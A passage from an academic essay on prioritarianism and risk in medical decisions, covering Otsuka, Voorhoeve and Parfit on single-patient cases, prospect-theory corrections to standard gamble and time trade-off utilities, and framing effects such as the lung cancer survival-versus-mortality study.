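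Otsuka has three objections. First, we can recognise impersonal value in an ecosystem or an unseen wilderness, but he finds none in the nephew's future, let alone enough to override the interests of the only person affected. Second, Parfit's own defence refers only to what is at stake for the person. Third, prioritarianism is attractive because it expresses concern for people in need, so it loses its appeal when it becomes a theory about making the world better.

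The comparison with ecosystems seems unfair, because impersonal value in the prioritarian's sense still depends entirely on how people's lives go, and only the weighting is not the person's own. Otsuka's last objection is harder to answer. If Cathy, who is healthy and has nowhere to play, asks why her parent chose the city, a prioritarian can't say that it was the best choice for her. It may be little comfort to hear that a benefit to her would have mattered more if she had been disabled.

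Porter accepts an even less welcome consequence, that maximising a person's expected utility may do her an injustice even if she prefers it. He treats prioritarianism as a theory of justice whose purpose is to protect people from bad outcomes, and he compares it with punishment. Suppose Emma deserves ten years in prison, and we could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate freedom. We could justify the gamble on the ground that the possible gain and loss would both be hers, but someone who believes in deserved punishment would ignore this. The analogy shows that an appeal to one person's interests isn't always decisive. It is less persuasive about medicine, because treatment is supposed to benefit the patient and most people don't think punishment is supposed to benefit the person punished.

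Segall, in *In defense of priority (and equality)*, argues that the priority view survives Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection, but that its defenders can then no longer make a common complaint against egalitarians. The complaint is that an egalitarian must see something good in levelling down, such as blinding everyone so that all are equal, though it benefits nobody, but choosing the city isn't better in expectation for anybody either.

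### From one person to many

Otsuka and Voorhoeve also give an argument that doesn't assume a stranger may simply maximise expected utility. They adapted Cathy's case from one by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which the parent has two children and knows that Ben will be disabled and Ann will be healthy. The numbers are the same, with 39 for Ben and 60 for Ann in the city, and 30 and 70 in the suburb. Most people who aren't utilitarians would choose the city. The parent can't tell Ben that the suburb was a reasonable gamble for his sake, because it had no chance of benefiting him.

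A prioritarian who weights only final outcomes has equally strong reason to choose the city in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this ignores the difference between one person's possible futures and the lives of separate people. In another of their examples, Denise and Edmund would each have a well-being of 60 in the city. The suburban school is equally likely to be excellent at sport or poor at art. If Denise cares about both, she will either gain or fall to 50. If she cares only about sport and Edmund only about art, either she will gain or he will fall to 50. With square-root weighting, the possible gain must be at least about 10.9 to justify risking the loss of 10, whether the loss would fall on Denise or on Edmund. Even someone who would be very cautious on Denise's behalf might want a larger gain in the second version.

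Porter denies that any such shift is necessary, as do Algander and Reisner. Parfit instead changes the theory to allow for one. He gives priority to people with low expected well-being as well as to people who end up badly off. In Cathy's case these two kinds of priority conflict. If we use square roots for both, the suburb is better by 0.035 on expected levels (√50 compared with √49.5), and the city is better by 0.074 on outcomes. With equal weight on each, the city is still better, but less clearly than in the case of Ann and Ben, where both kinds of priority favour it. Otsuka admits that this hybrid view accounts for the shift, but still objects that it sometimes requires us to act against the expected interests of the only person affected.

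Parfit also questions whether Otsuka and Voorhoeve can defend their own verdicts. Suppose a parent has two children, Frank and Gwyneth, and knows that exactly one of them will be disabled but not which. The suburb is the better prospect for each child, with the same figures as for Cathy. Yet Otsuka and Voorhoeve would choose the city, because the suburb is certain to benefit a better-off child at the expense of a worse-off one. Parfit points out, about a case of the same form, that nothing differs from each child's point of view. If Frank turns out to be disabled, he faced the same odds as Cathy and suffered the same loss, so it is unclear why he should have a complaint about the suburb if she has none.

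They would answer that Frank can point to a sister who received the benefit instead of him, whereas Cathy can't point to anyone. This is a real difference, but it concerns how Frank compares with someone else, and prioritarians don't think such comparisons matter in themselves. Appealing to equality doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012) show in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* that someone who cares only about how unequal the outcomes are can't explain the shift, because one person's gamble and a gamble divided between two people can produce the same pattern of inequality. They think an egalitarian must also consider each person's chances, or the strength of people's competing claims.

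All these verdicts leave aside how well off other people are. In practice, a bedridden patient is usually worse off than most people, so an egalitarian also has a reason to give her the treatment that would help in the worse condition. Parfit reports that Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept this. A prioritarian doctor and an egalitarian one might therefore give her the same treatment for different reasons.

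### What changes if she can say what she wants

If Dick wakes up and asks for the treatment with the greater expected benefit, Parfit thinks the doctors should give it to him. The other treatment might make the outcome better, but respect for his autonomy outweighs this. Dick wouldn't be acting wrongly either, since people aren't always obliged to do what is best when only their own well-being is involved. Prioritarians and their critics would therefore often agree about how to treat a conscious patient.

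Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, use autonomy to explain why one-person cases feel different from two-person cases. We respect someone's superficial autonomy by deferring to what she actually prefers, as we should when she picks a romantic partner for mistaken reasons. We respect her deep autonomy by deferring to what she would prefer, given her own values, if she were informed and thinking clearly. If you know that a friend wants to eat healthily but wrongly believes that sugary cereal is good for him, you respect his deep autonomy by giving him oatmeal. A prioritarian who values autonomy in either sense has a reason to follow one person's wishes that doesn't apply when two people's interests conflict.

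Otsuka and Voorhoeve rule out this explanation by supposing that the child is too young to have informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens reply that if we know nothing about what this child values, we can't work out her well-being from her preferences, or from those she would have if better informed. The figures of 60 and 39 must then come from a list of things that are good for anyone, whatever they want. Many prioritarians don't accept such a list, so they can reject the example.

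A doctor often doesn't know which treatment an unconscious patient would choose but can learn something about her from her family, such as that she is a keen walker and hates depending on people. That would give him some evidence about what would benefit her and some guidance about how to respect her. If he knows nothing about her, respect for her autonomy doesn't favour either treatment, so he has to consider what usually benefits people and how much extra weight, if any, to give to the worse condition.

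### Deciding as one would with full information

When a decision affects several people, each person's preference may depend on not knowing who will lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both one of two medicines.

| | If Adam is the lucky one (probability ½) | If Bill is the lucky one (probability ½) | Expected utility for each child |
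|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

A utility of 1 stands for full sight, 0.8 for a considerable impairment and 0.65 for a severe one. The risky medicine is the better prospect for each boy, so Teresa should choose it according to ex ante Pareto. But if she knew that Adam would be the lucky one, she would choose the equal medicine, because she thinks that restoring his sight fully would not justify leaving Bill with the severe impairment. If she knew that Bill would be lucky, she would choose the equal medicine for Adam's sake. She doesn't know which boy will be lucky, but she knows that she would choose the equal medicine either way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that it would be irrational to choose anything else now.

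The argument depends on Teresa's concern for the worse off. A utilitarian who knew that Adam would be lucky would still choose the risky medicine. The argument also assumes that a fair chance of full sight does little to make up for the inequality afterwards. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that if equal chances matter enough in themselves, the risky medicine might be best in both columns. But for someone with Teresa's values the argument is powerful, because the boys' guardians would agree on the risky medicine only while neither knew which boy would lose.

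Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say explicitly that their principle doesn't cover cases like Cathy's. With full information, her parent would choose the suburb if Cathy was going to be healthy and the city if she wasn't, rather than the same place either way. A stranger can therefore reject the unanimous preferences of a group and still follow the preference of one person.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respect for autonomy would require Teresa to give Adam and Bill the risky medicine even if both were adults and asked for it. Their request would rest on incomplete information, and the medicines are hers, so refusing would not interfere with any choice they have a right to make. A doctor is in a different position if her patients have asked her to look after their interests.

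Their real example involves both roles. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force had to decide whether to recommend routine breast screening for women in their forties. It judged that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits, although screening would prevent some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that doctors shouldn't advise a patient to do something when the expected harms to her outweigh the expected benefits. But they think public officials might reasonably take money from services that bring every woman a modest benefit and use it to reduce false alarms enough to make screening worth having. This could leave each woman's overall prospects slightly worse, but those who would otherwise have died early would be much better off.

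### What the surveys asked

Otsuka and Voorhoeve supported their original argument with surveys. According to Algander and Reisner, these show that people tend to be indifferent between the two treatments for themselves but prefer treatment A for a group in which half will develop one impairment and half the other. Porter accepts that the research supports the judgement about the group, but notes that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cited no survey at that point for their claim that a stranger may share one patient's indifference. This is compatible with Algander and Reisner's account, because the indifference they report concerns only what people would want for themselves.

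Nord and colleagues mainly propose a way to value health programmes that combines the values patients or former patients give to health states with the general population's views about how to distribute care. To use invented figures, suppose that easing the very severe impairment and curing the slight one each added 0.1 to a patient's health. If the public thought that severity made the first improvement three times as important, it would count as 0.3 in estimating value to society. Nord and colleagues also suggest that a year of life gained by a disabled person should count as a full year, as long as that person considers it better than being dead. Ten more years for a bedridden patient would then count as ten, whatever weight surveys gave to being bedridden. These are judgements about dividing resources among many people, and a preference for the worse off in that setting doesn't show what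 anyone thinks about a patient considered alone.

A 1998 study by Peter Ubel and colleagues comes closer to the disputed case. As Porter describes it, people rated conditions on a scale from death to normal health, first imagining that they had the condition themselves and then that somebody else did. They also rated the benefit of curing the other person. The ratings didn't differ significantly. Otsuka and Voorhoeve took this to mean that people would prefer the same treatments for a single stranger as for themselves. Porter objects that rating how bad a condition is for someone is not the same as deciding which treatment she should have. He seems to be right, because a prioritarian would also expect the ratings to match. She agrees with Otsuka about how much each treatment would benefit the patient and disagrees only about what to do given those benefits.

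In their later chapter, Otsuka and Voorhoeve claim more generally that people give much more weight to the worst off when gains and losses fall on different people than when they fall within one life. They note that Bognar (2012), in *Empirical and Armchair Ethics*, disputes whether the findings support their argument. A more direct survey would ask which treatment a doctor should give one unconscious patient when nobody else is affected, and compare the answers with what the same respondents want for themselves. If they were more cautious for the patient, that would show that Porter's intuition is common, but not that it is correct. Porter makes the same point about Otsuka and Voorhoeve's intuition.

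### The facts that matter to each view

No survey can settle whether benefits to the worse off matter more, but all four views have practical consequences that depend on facts. Otsuka's method can measure an actual patient's benefits only if her answers about different gambles are consistent enough to yield one scale. If preferences are fallible evidence, a doctor needs to know how much a question's wording can change the answer when the treatments stay the same. Separating a patient's attitude to risk from her benefit requires that attitude to be fairly stable from one gamble to the next, since otherwise there is nothing definite to subtract. Parfit's duty of caution applies when we don't know what someone would prefer, so its importance in medicine depends on how often relatives, doctors or statistical models can predict what a patient would have chosen.

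## Do choices between gambles give a consistent measure of benefit?

If one utility scale fits all of a patient's preferences, researchers should get the same number for a health state whichever gamble they ask her about. Health economists calculate benefits from ordinary people's answers, so they need to know how much the numbers differ between gambles.

### Four kinds of question

Researchers also call the standard gamble "probability equivalence", because the person names a probability. Suppose a patient finds ten years with her condition as good as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of ten healthy years and a 20 per cent chance of death. Her condition then has a utility of 0.8. Suppose also that her preferences obey expected utility theory and that every year of life counts equally for her.

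In certainty equivalence, the researcher instead fixes the gamble at an 80 per cent chance of ten healthy years and asks her how many certain years with the condition would be as good. She should say ten. In a time trade-off, she should find ten years with the condition as good as eight healthy years. The researcher can also ask her to compare two gambles that both carry a risk of death. She should find a 50 per cent chance of ten years with the condition as good as a 40 per cent chance of ten healthy years, and 40 divided by 50 is again 0.8.

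Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, put linked questions of this kind to the same people in two stages. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone says $40 for certain is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the researchers later ask what chance of $100 would be as good as $40, she should say 50 per cent. If she says 60 per cent, $40 has a utility of 0.5 by her first answer and 0.6 by her second. Unequal weighting of probabilities can't explain the difference, because the same gamble should match $40 both times, whatever weights she uses.

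Hershey and Schoemaker found serious inconsistencies in all four of their experiments. Random error could have caused some bias, but not the pattern they found. They suggested that when people have to name a probability, they think of the sure outcome as something they already have. The gamble then seems to offer a gain or a loss, rather than a gain or nothing, and people become more cautious.

In health research, standard gambles usually produce higher utilities than time trade-offs. The traditional explanation is that extra years matter less to people the more years they already expect. Suppose the utility of healthy years is proportional to the square root of their number, and someone finds ten years with a condition as good as nine healthy ones. The condition then has a utility of √9 ÷ √10, or about 0.95, but the usual calculation, 9 ÷ 10, gives 0.9, so the time trade-off utility is too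 low. *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities…* (Bleichrodt, 2002) argues that standard gamble utilities are also too high.

### Weighted probabilities and loss aversion

His argument uses prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people actually choose between gambles. For the version in Tversky and Kahneman (1992), *Advances in Prospect Theory*, 25 graduate students chose between gambles and sure sums of money in three one-hour sessions. The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14 and a 95 per cent chance at only $78. People therefore seem to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman described the weights with the formula

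w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Their median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 90 per cent chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.71, and a 10 per cent chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.17.

The theory's other main distortion is loss aversion. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only with an even chance of winning at least $202. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of the loss-aversion factor, λ (lambda), was 2.25, so a loss counted more than twice as much as an equal gain.

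Both distortions raise the value that the standard gamble gives to a health state. A patient who takes her current condition as the starting point sees death as a loss and full health as a gain. She will want a high chance of full health before she risks death, and a higher one still if she treats a 90 per cent chance as though it were 71 per cent. Loss aversion also raises the time trade-off value, because she has to give up years of life, and so does the tendency of people who answer in years to pay extra attention to years. But she values distant years less, which lowers the time trade-off value, and Bleichrodt suggests that the method's errors may roughly cancel out. This would explain some tentative evidence that time trade-offs match people's preferences better than standard gambles do.

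### Correcting an answer of 0.90

Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker had earlier considered the unconscious patient with inconsistent survey answers in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). They proposed using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates to remove the distortions from such answers, then applying ordinary expected utility theory to the corrected numbers.

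For the standard gamble, let U be the utility of the condition, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for full health. Starting from the condition, full health is a gain of 1 − U and the worst outcome is a loss of U. If p is the chance of full health that she names, her indifference means that

w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U,

where w⁺ gives the weights for gains and w⁻ those for losses. Solving for U gives

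U = w⁺(p) ÷ [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)].

Without loss aversion or weighting, this reduces to U = p, the usual rule. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, an answer of 0.90 becomes

0.712 ÷ (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) ≈ 0.65.

A correction this large can change which treatment a doctor should recommend. Suppose the patient in the two-treatment case answers two standard gambles in which the worst outcome is the very severe impairment instead of death. She finds the slight impairment as good as a 90 per cent chance of full health, and the severe impairment as good as a 20 per cent chance. Without the correction, her answers give treatment A an expected utility of 0.55 (half of 0.20 plus half of 0.90), while treatment B always has 0.50 on this scale. The correction lowers A to 0.40, which makes B the better treatment.

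This result depends on her taking the sure condition as her reference point. If her reference point is the worst outcome instead, everything else is a gain, and the corrected utility is w⁺(p). If it is full health, everything else is a loss, so loss aversion affects both options equally and cancels out, leaving 1 − w⁻(1 − p).

| Her reference point | Slight impairment (she answered 0.90) | Severe impairment (she answered 0.20) | Treatment A | Treatment B |
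|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| The sure condition | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The very severe impairment | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Full health | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

If her reference point was full health, as it may well be for someone who is still healthy, A is the better treatment after all. Hershey and Schoemaker's explanation suggests that the sure condition is the reference point, and several later studies support it. But people probably differ. Stiggelbout and Van Osch (2005), in *The Construction of Standard Gamble Utilities*, investigated this by asking 45 healthy people to think aloud while they answered standard gambles about rheumatoid arthritis. Related work by the same researchers suggests that some people use full health as their reference point. A doctor who applies the formula without knowing his patient's reference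 point could therefore recommend the wrong treatment, even if prospect theory describes her choices perfectly.

### Five methods compared

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's correction removed the differences between probability equivalence and certainty equivalence in their own experiment. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) tested whether it would also work for other methods, using 65 economics students at the University of Murcia. The students attended five sessions of about an hour, at least a week apart, and used a different method in each. Before every session they took a practice question home, and they had to explain their answer before they could start.

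The students valued two health states. Both involved some problems with walking and self-care, moderate pain or discomfort, and moderate anxiety or depression. In state A people could carry on with their usual activities, such as work and study, and in state B they could not. The researchers asked about 13, 24 and 38 years in each state, which made six questions per method. For each question, they offered a series of choices and narrowed the range until the student was indifferent, instead of asking directly for the number that would make two options equally good.

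Three of the methods compared a sure outcome with a gamble, and two compared a pair of gambles. Each student's answer to the standard gamble also became the probability in the other two questions with a sure outcome. Anyone whose preferences obeyed expected utility theory should therefore have answered both of those with the number of years in the original question. These are the median answers for 24 years in state A, with death as the other possible outcome of every gamble:

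| Question | Median answer | Utility by the usual calculation | Utility after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance of 24 healthy years is as good as 24 years in state A for certain? | 68% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| How many years in state A for certain are as good as that chance of 24 healthy years? | 27 years | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| That chance of how many healthy years is as good as 24 years in state A for certain? | 28 years | 0.79 | 0.47 |
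| What chance of 24 healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in state A? | 17% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| A 35% chance of how many healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in state A? | 11 years | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The utilities are calculated from the median answers. In the second row, for example, the usual calculation is 0.68 × 24 ÷ 27 = 0.60. The last column uses Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. The reference point is the sure state in the first and third rows and death in the others.

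On the usual calculation, methods that included a sure outcome gave higher utilities than methods that compared two gambles. The widest gap between methods was 0.39, for 38 years in state A. If a treatment restored someone in that state to full health, the choice of method could make the benefit look about four times as large. But the two methods that compared gambles did not differ significantly from each other. Bleichrodt and colleagues took this as further evidence that people violate expected utility theory mainly when one option is safe, as in the Allais choices. In *Lottery Equivalents*, McCord and de Neufville (1986) had proposed comparing pairs of gambles for this reason.

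After correction, the first three methods give results close to one another and to the uncorrected comparisons of two gambles. But the correction raises one of those comparisons from 0.49 to 0.70. The formula assumes that people greatly overweight a probability such as 17 per cent, and these students apparently didn't. When Bleichrodt and colleagues estimated weighting and loss aversion from the students' own answers, they found less of both than Tversky and Kahneman had. Their median estimates of λ ranged from 1.5 to 2.1, and individuals differed widely.

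The researchers compared all ten pairs of methods for each of the six combinations of health state and duration. Under expected utility theory, 44 of these 60 comparisons showed a significant difference. Under prospect theory, the number fell to 33 with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates and to 15 with estimates fitted to the students. Some of the improvement from fitting was to be expected, because it gives the theory more freedom to match the data. Some differences also remained, particularly for state A, where the corrected standard gamble was too low.

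Bleichrodt and colleagues do not think their experiment alone is enough to recommend that researchers ignore prospect theory and simply ask people to compare two gambles. The two methods agreed only when the researchers assumed that every year of life counts equally, an assumption that earlier studies mostly contradict. When the researchers allowed later years to count for less, the two methods differed significantly in all six cases. The experiment also had practical limits. Every student took the methods in the same order, and the researchers left out 19 students for state B, and two for state A, who did not always prefer a longer life in that state.

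Even so, the result is relevant to the two-treatment case, in which neither option is safe. A patient might compare treatments A and B more consistently than she would answer a standard gamble about either impairment, but she could still give outcomes weights that differ from their probabilities. If her reference point is her present full health, every other outcome is a loss, so loss aversion doesn't affect the comparison. Tversky and Kahneman's formula then gives the worse outcome of an even gamble a weight of about 0.45 and the better outcome 0.55. If she were indifferent between the treatments, this would imply that easing the very severe impairment is about 1.2 times as large a benefit as curing the slight one.

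### Rival explanations and later corrections

People may also like certainty for its own sake. The study's working-paper version, *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (2005), includes a model by Enrico Diecidue, Ulrich Schmidt and Wakker that gives sure outcomes extra value. Fitting the model to the students' answers required raising the utility of sure outcomes by 26 to 66 per cent. The model correctly predicts that utilities are higher when one option is safe and that the methods agree when both options are risky. But it can't explain why the three methods with a sure outcome disagreed with one another, and 34 of the 60 comparisons still showed significant differences.

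Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, also found that expected utility theory works well when no option is close to certain, but near certainty it failed for about 40 per cent of their subjects. Their results strongly contradicted prospect theory's account of probability weighting, and they considered a direct preference for certainty as an alternative explanation. If that preference is the cause, a high answer to a standard gamble partly measures relief at avoiding the gamble, and a health agency that uses that answer to weight the condition counts the relief as quality of life.

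Economists still disagree about prospect theory. In 2020 Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger published experiments that they thought refuted the part of the theory in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank. Wakker, in *Papers, Books, & Their Abstracts*, replies that their experiments captured simple rules of thumb rather than genuine preferences. Others have concluded that loss aversion disappears when the stakes are small. *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size* traces this conclusion to a definition that may confuse loss aversion with differences in how people weight the probabilities of gains and losses. Health economists have less reason to worry about small stakes, since a standard gamble usually involves a risk of death. But the correction relies on the theory's weights, so it matters to them whether those weights are correct.

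One improvement is to measure each person's distortions separately. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, did this with 99 students in Rotterdam but excluded two of them for refusing to give up any years of life. The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and valued three health states by time trade-off and by standard gamble. They also answered questions about medicines that would lengthen or shorten life, which were used to measure how each student weighted probabilities, felt about losses and valued extra years. About 72 per cent were loss averse, and the median loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 2.

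For the mildest condition, slight problems with walking and usual activities, the average utility was 0.67 by time trade-off and 0.75 by standard gamble. After correction, the averages were 0.49 and 0.51, and the methods no longer differed significantly for any of the three conditions. But when Lipman and colleagues replaced each student's measured distortions with standard curves, such as Tversky and Kahneman's formula, significant differences remained.

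The corrected values agree at 0.5, which seems too low because it implies that ten years with slight problems are worth only about five healthy ones. The Dutch national value for the same condition is 0.876. A treatment that cured it for ten years would provide 1.2 QALYs using the national value and about 5 using the corrected values. Lipman and colleagues acknowledge that their values are low, and suggest that their young, healthy sample and their framing of the questions may be partly responsible. They want further tests with the general public before anyone relies on the method. Two methods can also agree because they share an error. As Bleichrodt and colleagues note, there is no gold standard for utility, so making the answers consistent does not prove that they are closer to what people really prefer.

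### Is loss aversion a mistake?

Bleichrodt thinks weighting and loss aversion are biases that should not influence recommendations. He argues that expected utility theory is the leading account of how people ought to choose, while its rivals mainly describe how people do choose. He concludes that a health agency should follow expected utility theory but use the best descriptive theory to interpret people's answers. Buchak would dispute that the agency should follow expected utility theory, since she defends giving extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Lipman and colleagues correct for loss aversion to make the two methods agree, and explicitly don't claim that it is irrational.

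A reversed time trade-off gives the best reason to call loss aversion a mistake. Suppose a woman says that ten years with a condition are as good as nine healthy years, which gives the condition a utility of 0.9. A researcher then asks how many years with the condition would be as good as nine healthy years. She now starts from good health and has to give it up for extra years. If she is loss averse, she will ask for more than ten, perhaps twelve, and the utility falls to 0.75. Neither the condition nor the value of a year has changed between the questions, so it is hard to see how both answers could measure what the condition is like for her.

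But losing an ability could be worse for a patient than never having had it. For example, a patient who can walk long distances may have organised her friendships around it. Correcting her answer for loss aversion would then remove a real harm from the measure. The usual reply is that such harms belong in the utility of the outcome, along with pain and immobility. That works if a doctor can describe the outcome fully enough, but a short survey description such as "some problems walking about" leaves out what a person had before.

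The reply is also less convincing for someone who actually faces the gamble. Suppose a patient has lived with a condition for years, and an operation would either restore her to full health or kill her. She tells her surgeon that she would accept it only if the chance of success were at least 90 per cent, but he can offer only 80. By the formula, her condition has a utility of 0.65, which is less than 0.80, so she should have the operation. The surgeon would then be telling her to take a gamble she has just refused. Loss aversion may have made her too cautious, by leading her to give death more than double weight when she had already allowed for how bad it would be. But he can't infer this from a formula based on 25 graduate students' choices about money, and would need to talk to her about it.

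Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker don't suggest that he should do otherwise. They intend the correction for cases where nobody can go back and discuss a person's inconsistencies with her. So it seems better suited to an old survey, in which healthy people imagined a condition and the question supplied the starting point, than to a patient who has the condition and can still answer.

### How the findings affect the four views

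None of this refutes Otsuka, whose ideal chooser would answer consistently. But it is harder to discover what that chooser would say when a real student's answers imply utilities of both 0.68 and 0.49 for the same state. Otsuka's fallback, rank-dependent theory, is no better at fitting people's answers to a single scale. It is prospect theory without loss aversion, and under it 40 of the 60 comparisons in the five-method experiment still showed significant differences.

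The results are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to measure a patient's attitude to risk and subtract it from her choices. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students were cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses but took risks to get unlikely gains or avoid likely losses. Yet how a student valued likely gains had almost no correlation (0.05) with how she valued unlikely losses. Noise in individual choices would have lowered the correlation, but Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. Buchak could reply that people reach a reasonable attitude to risk by reflection, and that quick choices about money don't reveal it. A doctor who wants to defer to that attitude would then have to help the patient work it out.

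Parfit and Porter need the measurements as much as Otsuka does. In the example above, easing the very severe impairment is a benefit of 0.20 and curing the slight one is a benefit of 0.10, based on the uncorrected answers. On these figures, anyone would choose treatment A, whether or not they give priority to the worse off. After the correction with the sure condition as the reference point, the benefits are 0.15 and 0.35. A prioritarian should then choose A only if a benefit in the worse condition matters well over twice as much as an equal benefit in the better one.

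These results are easiest to accommodate for those who treat preferences as fallible evidence, because they can use what the experiments reveal about the errors. If answers to the standard gamble tend to be too high, an answer of 0.90 is still informative, because they can allow for the bias. For individual patients, Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend using several methods and first checking whether the differences between the results affect the decision. If every method favours treatment A, the doctor doesn't need to know which number is right. If the methods favour different treatments, he can show the patient what each of her answers implies and ask her to choose between the treatments directly.

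## Does the way a question is put distort the answer?

People sometimes choose one treatment when they read how many patients survive it and another when they read how many die, although the figures describe the same outcomes. Psychologists call this a framing effect. If a doctor's wording affects a patient's choice, that choice may not reliably show which treatment would benefit the patient more.

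### Surgery or radiation for lung cancer

The standard medical example comes from McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery offered a better chance of living for five years, but some patients died during the operation or soon afterwards. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) had interviewed people who actually had operable lung cancer and found them so averse to the risk of immediate death that radiation seemed the better plan for several of them.

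In the 1982 experiment, some respondents read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died.

| | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
|---|---|---|
| During treatment or just after it | 90 alive, 10 dead | 100 alive, none dead |
| After one year | 68 alive, 32 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead |
| After five years | 34 alive, 66 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

In *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021), 75 per cent of participants overall chose surgery when they read the survival figures, and 58 per cent did when they read the mortality figures. Different people read each version, so we can't tell which individuals the wording would have swayed, but it must have been able to sway at least 17 in every 100. If nobody would have chosen surgery only after reading the mortality figures, then 58 in every 100 would have chosen surgery and 25 radiation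 whichever figures they read.

Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report a wider gap among 553 respondents, fewer than half of the total: 82 per cent chose surgery when given survival figures and 56 per cent when given mortality figures. They think cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 per cent to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90 to 100 per cent. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians, or business students who knew statistics, than among patients. The website Statistics.com, in *Puzzle*, puts the share of physicians choosing surgery at 84 per cent with survival figures and 50 per cent with mortality figures.

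McNeil and colleagues also varied whether they named the treatments, and whether they gave the results as chances of surviving to each date or as life expectancy. Naming the treatments and giving life expectancy each made surgery substantially more popular in all three groups. But unlike switching between survival and mortality figures, these changes alter what people know. A patient who learns that a treatment is surgery can draw on what she has heard about operations, and life expectancy is an average, which doesn't show that some patients die immediately.

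A rough calculation shows why life expectancy is higher with surgery. If deaths fall evenly between the dates in the table, 100 surgery patients live a total of about 283 years in the first five years, and 100 radiation patients about 287. But 12 more of the surgery patients are alive at that point, and if the survivors of either treatment live another five years on average, the totals rise to about 453 years for surgery and 397 for radiation. So the advantage of surgery comes entirely after the fifth year. A patient who cares most about the next few years, or who is cautious about early death, could reasonably choose radiation. But seeing the results given as deaths instead of survivors is no reason for a patient to adopt those priorities.

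### How large and how common the effect is

By 2003 researchers had published at least 40 experiments on how the presentation of equivalent information affects health decisions. In those about surgery, people were one and a half times as likely to choose it after reading survival figures as after reading mortality figures (relative risk 1.51, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). The ratio in the 1982 experiment was smaller, about 1.29, with 75 per cent choosing surgery overall after reading survival figures and 58 per cent after reading mortality figures. The effect was less obvious in experiments about immunisation and healthy habits, and less convincing, though still present, in better-designed studies and studies of actual decisions.

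Later experiments have also found framing effects. *Endodontic retreatment decision-making* reports one in choices about repeating root-canal treatment, although it was not statistically significant in every subgroup. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) found that people were more willing to receive health information when the researchers worded the request positively. The same study failed to replicate the well-known finding that people tend to stay with the default option.

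The most famous framing effect concerns an imaginary disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one in three chance of saving all 600. When the same options are described as 400 people dying for certain or a one in three chance that nobody dies, most people prefer the gamble. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists four attempts to repeat the original study, all successful, though one was mainly about how people value information. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that loose wording caused the effect, since "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) tested this in *Exactly* and still found the effect when the wording was precise.

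Describing outcomes as deaths makes people more willing to gamble in the disease problem, but in the lung cancer problem it makes them less likely to choose the operation, which is usually considered the riskier option. A doctor therefore can't correct for wording by assuming that talk of death always makes people bolder or always makes them more cautious.

There is also evidence that wording often makes little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, combined 35 studies of 16,342 people, found in searches up to October 2007. Its review, *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*, covers two kinds of wording. One describes the same fact positively or negatively, such as a two in three chance of survival or a one in three chance of death. The other presents an action, such as having a screening test, in terms of what people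 gain by doing it or lose by not doing it.

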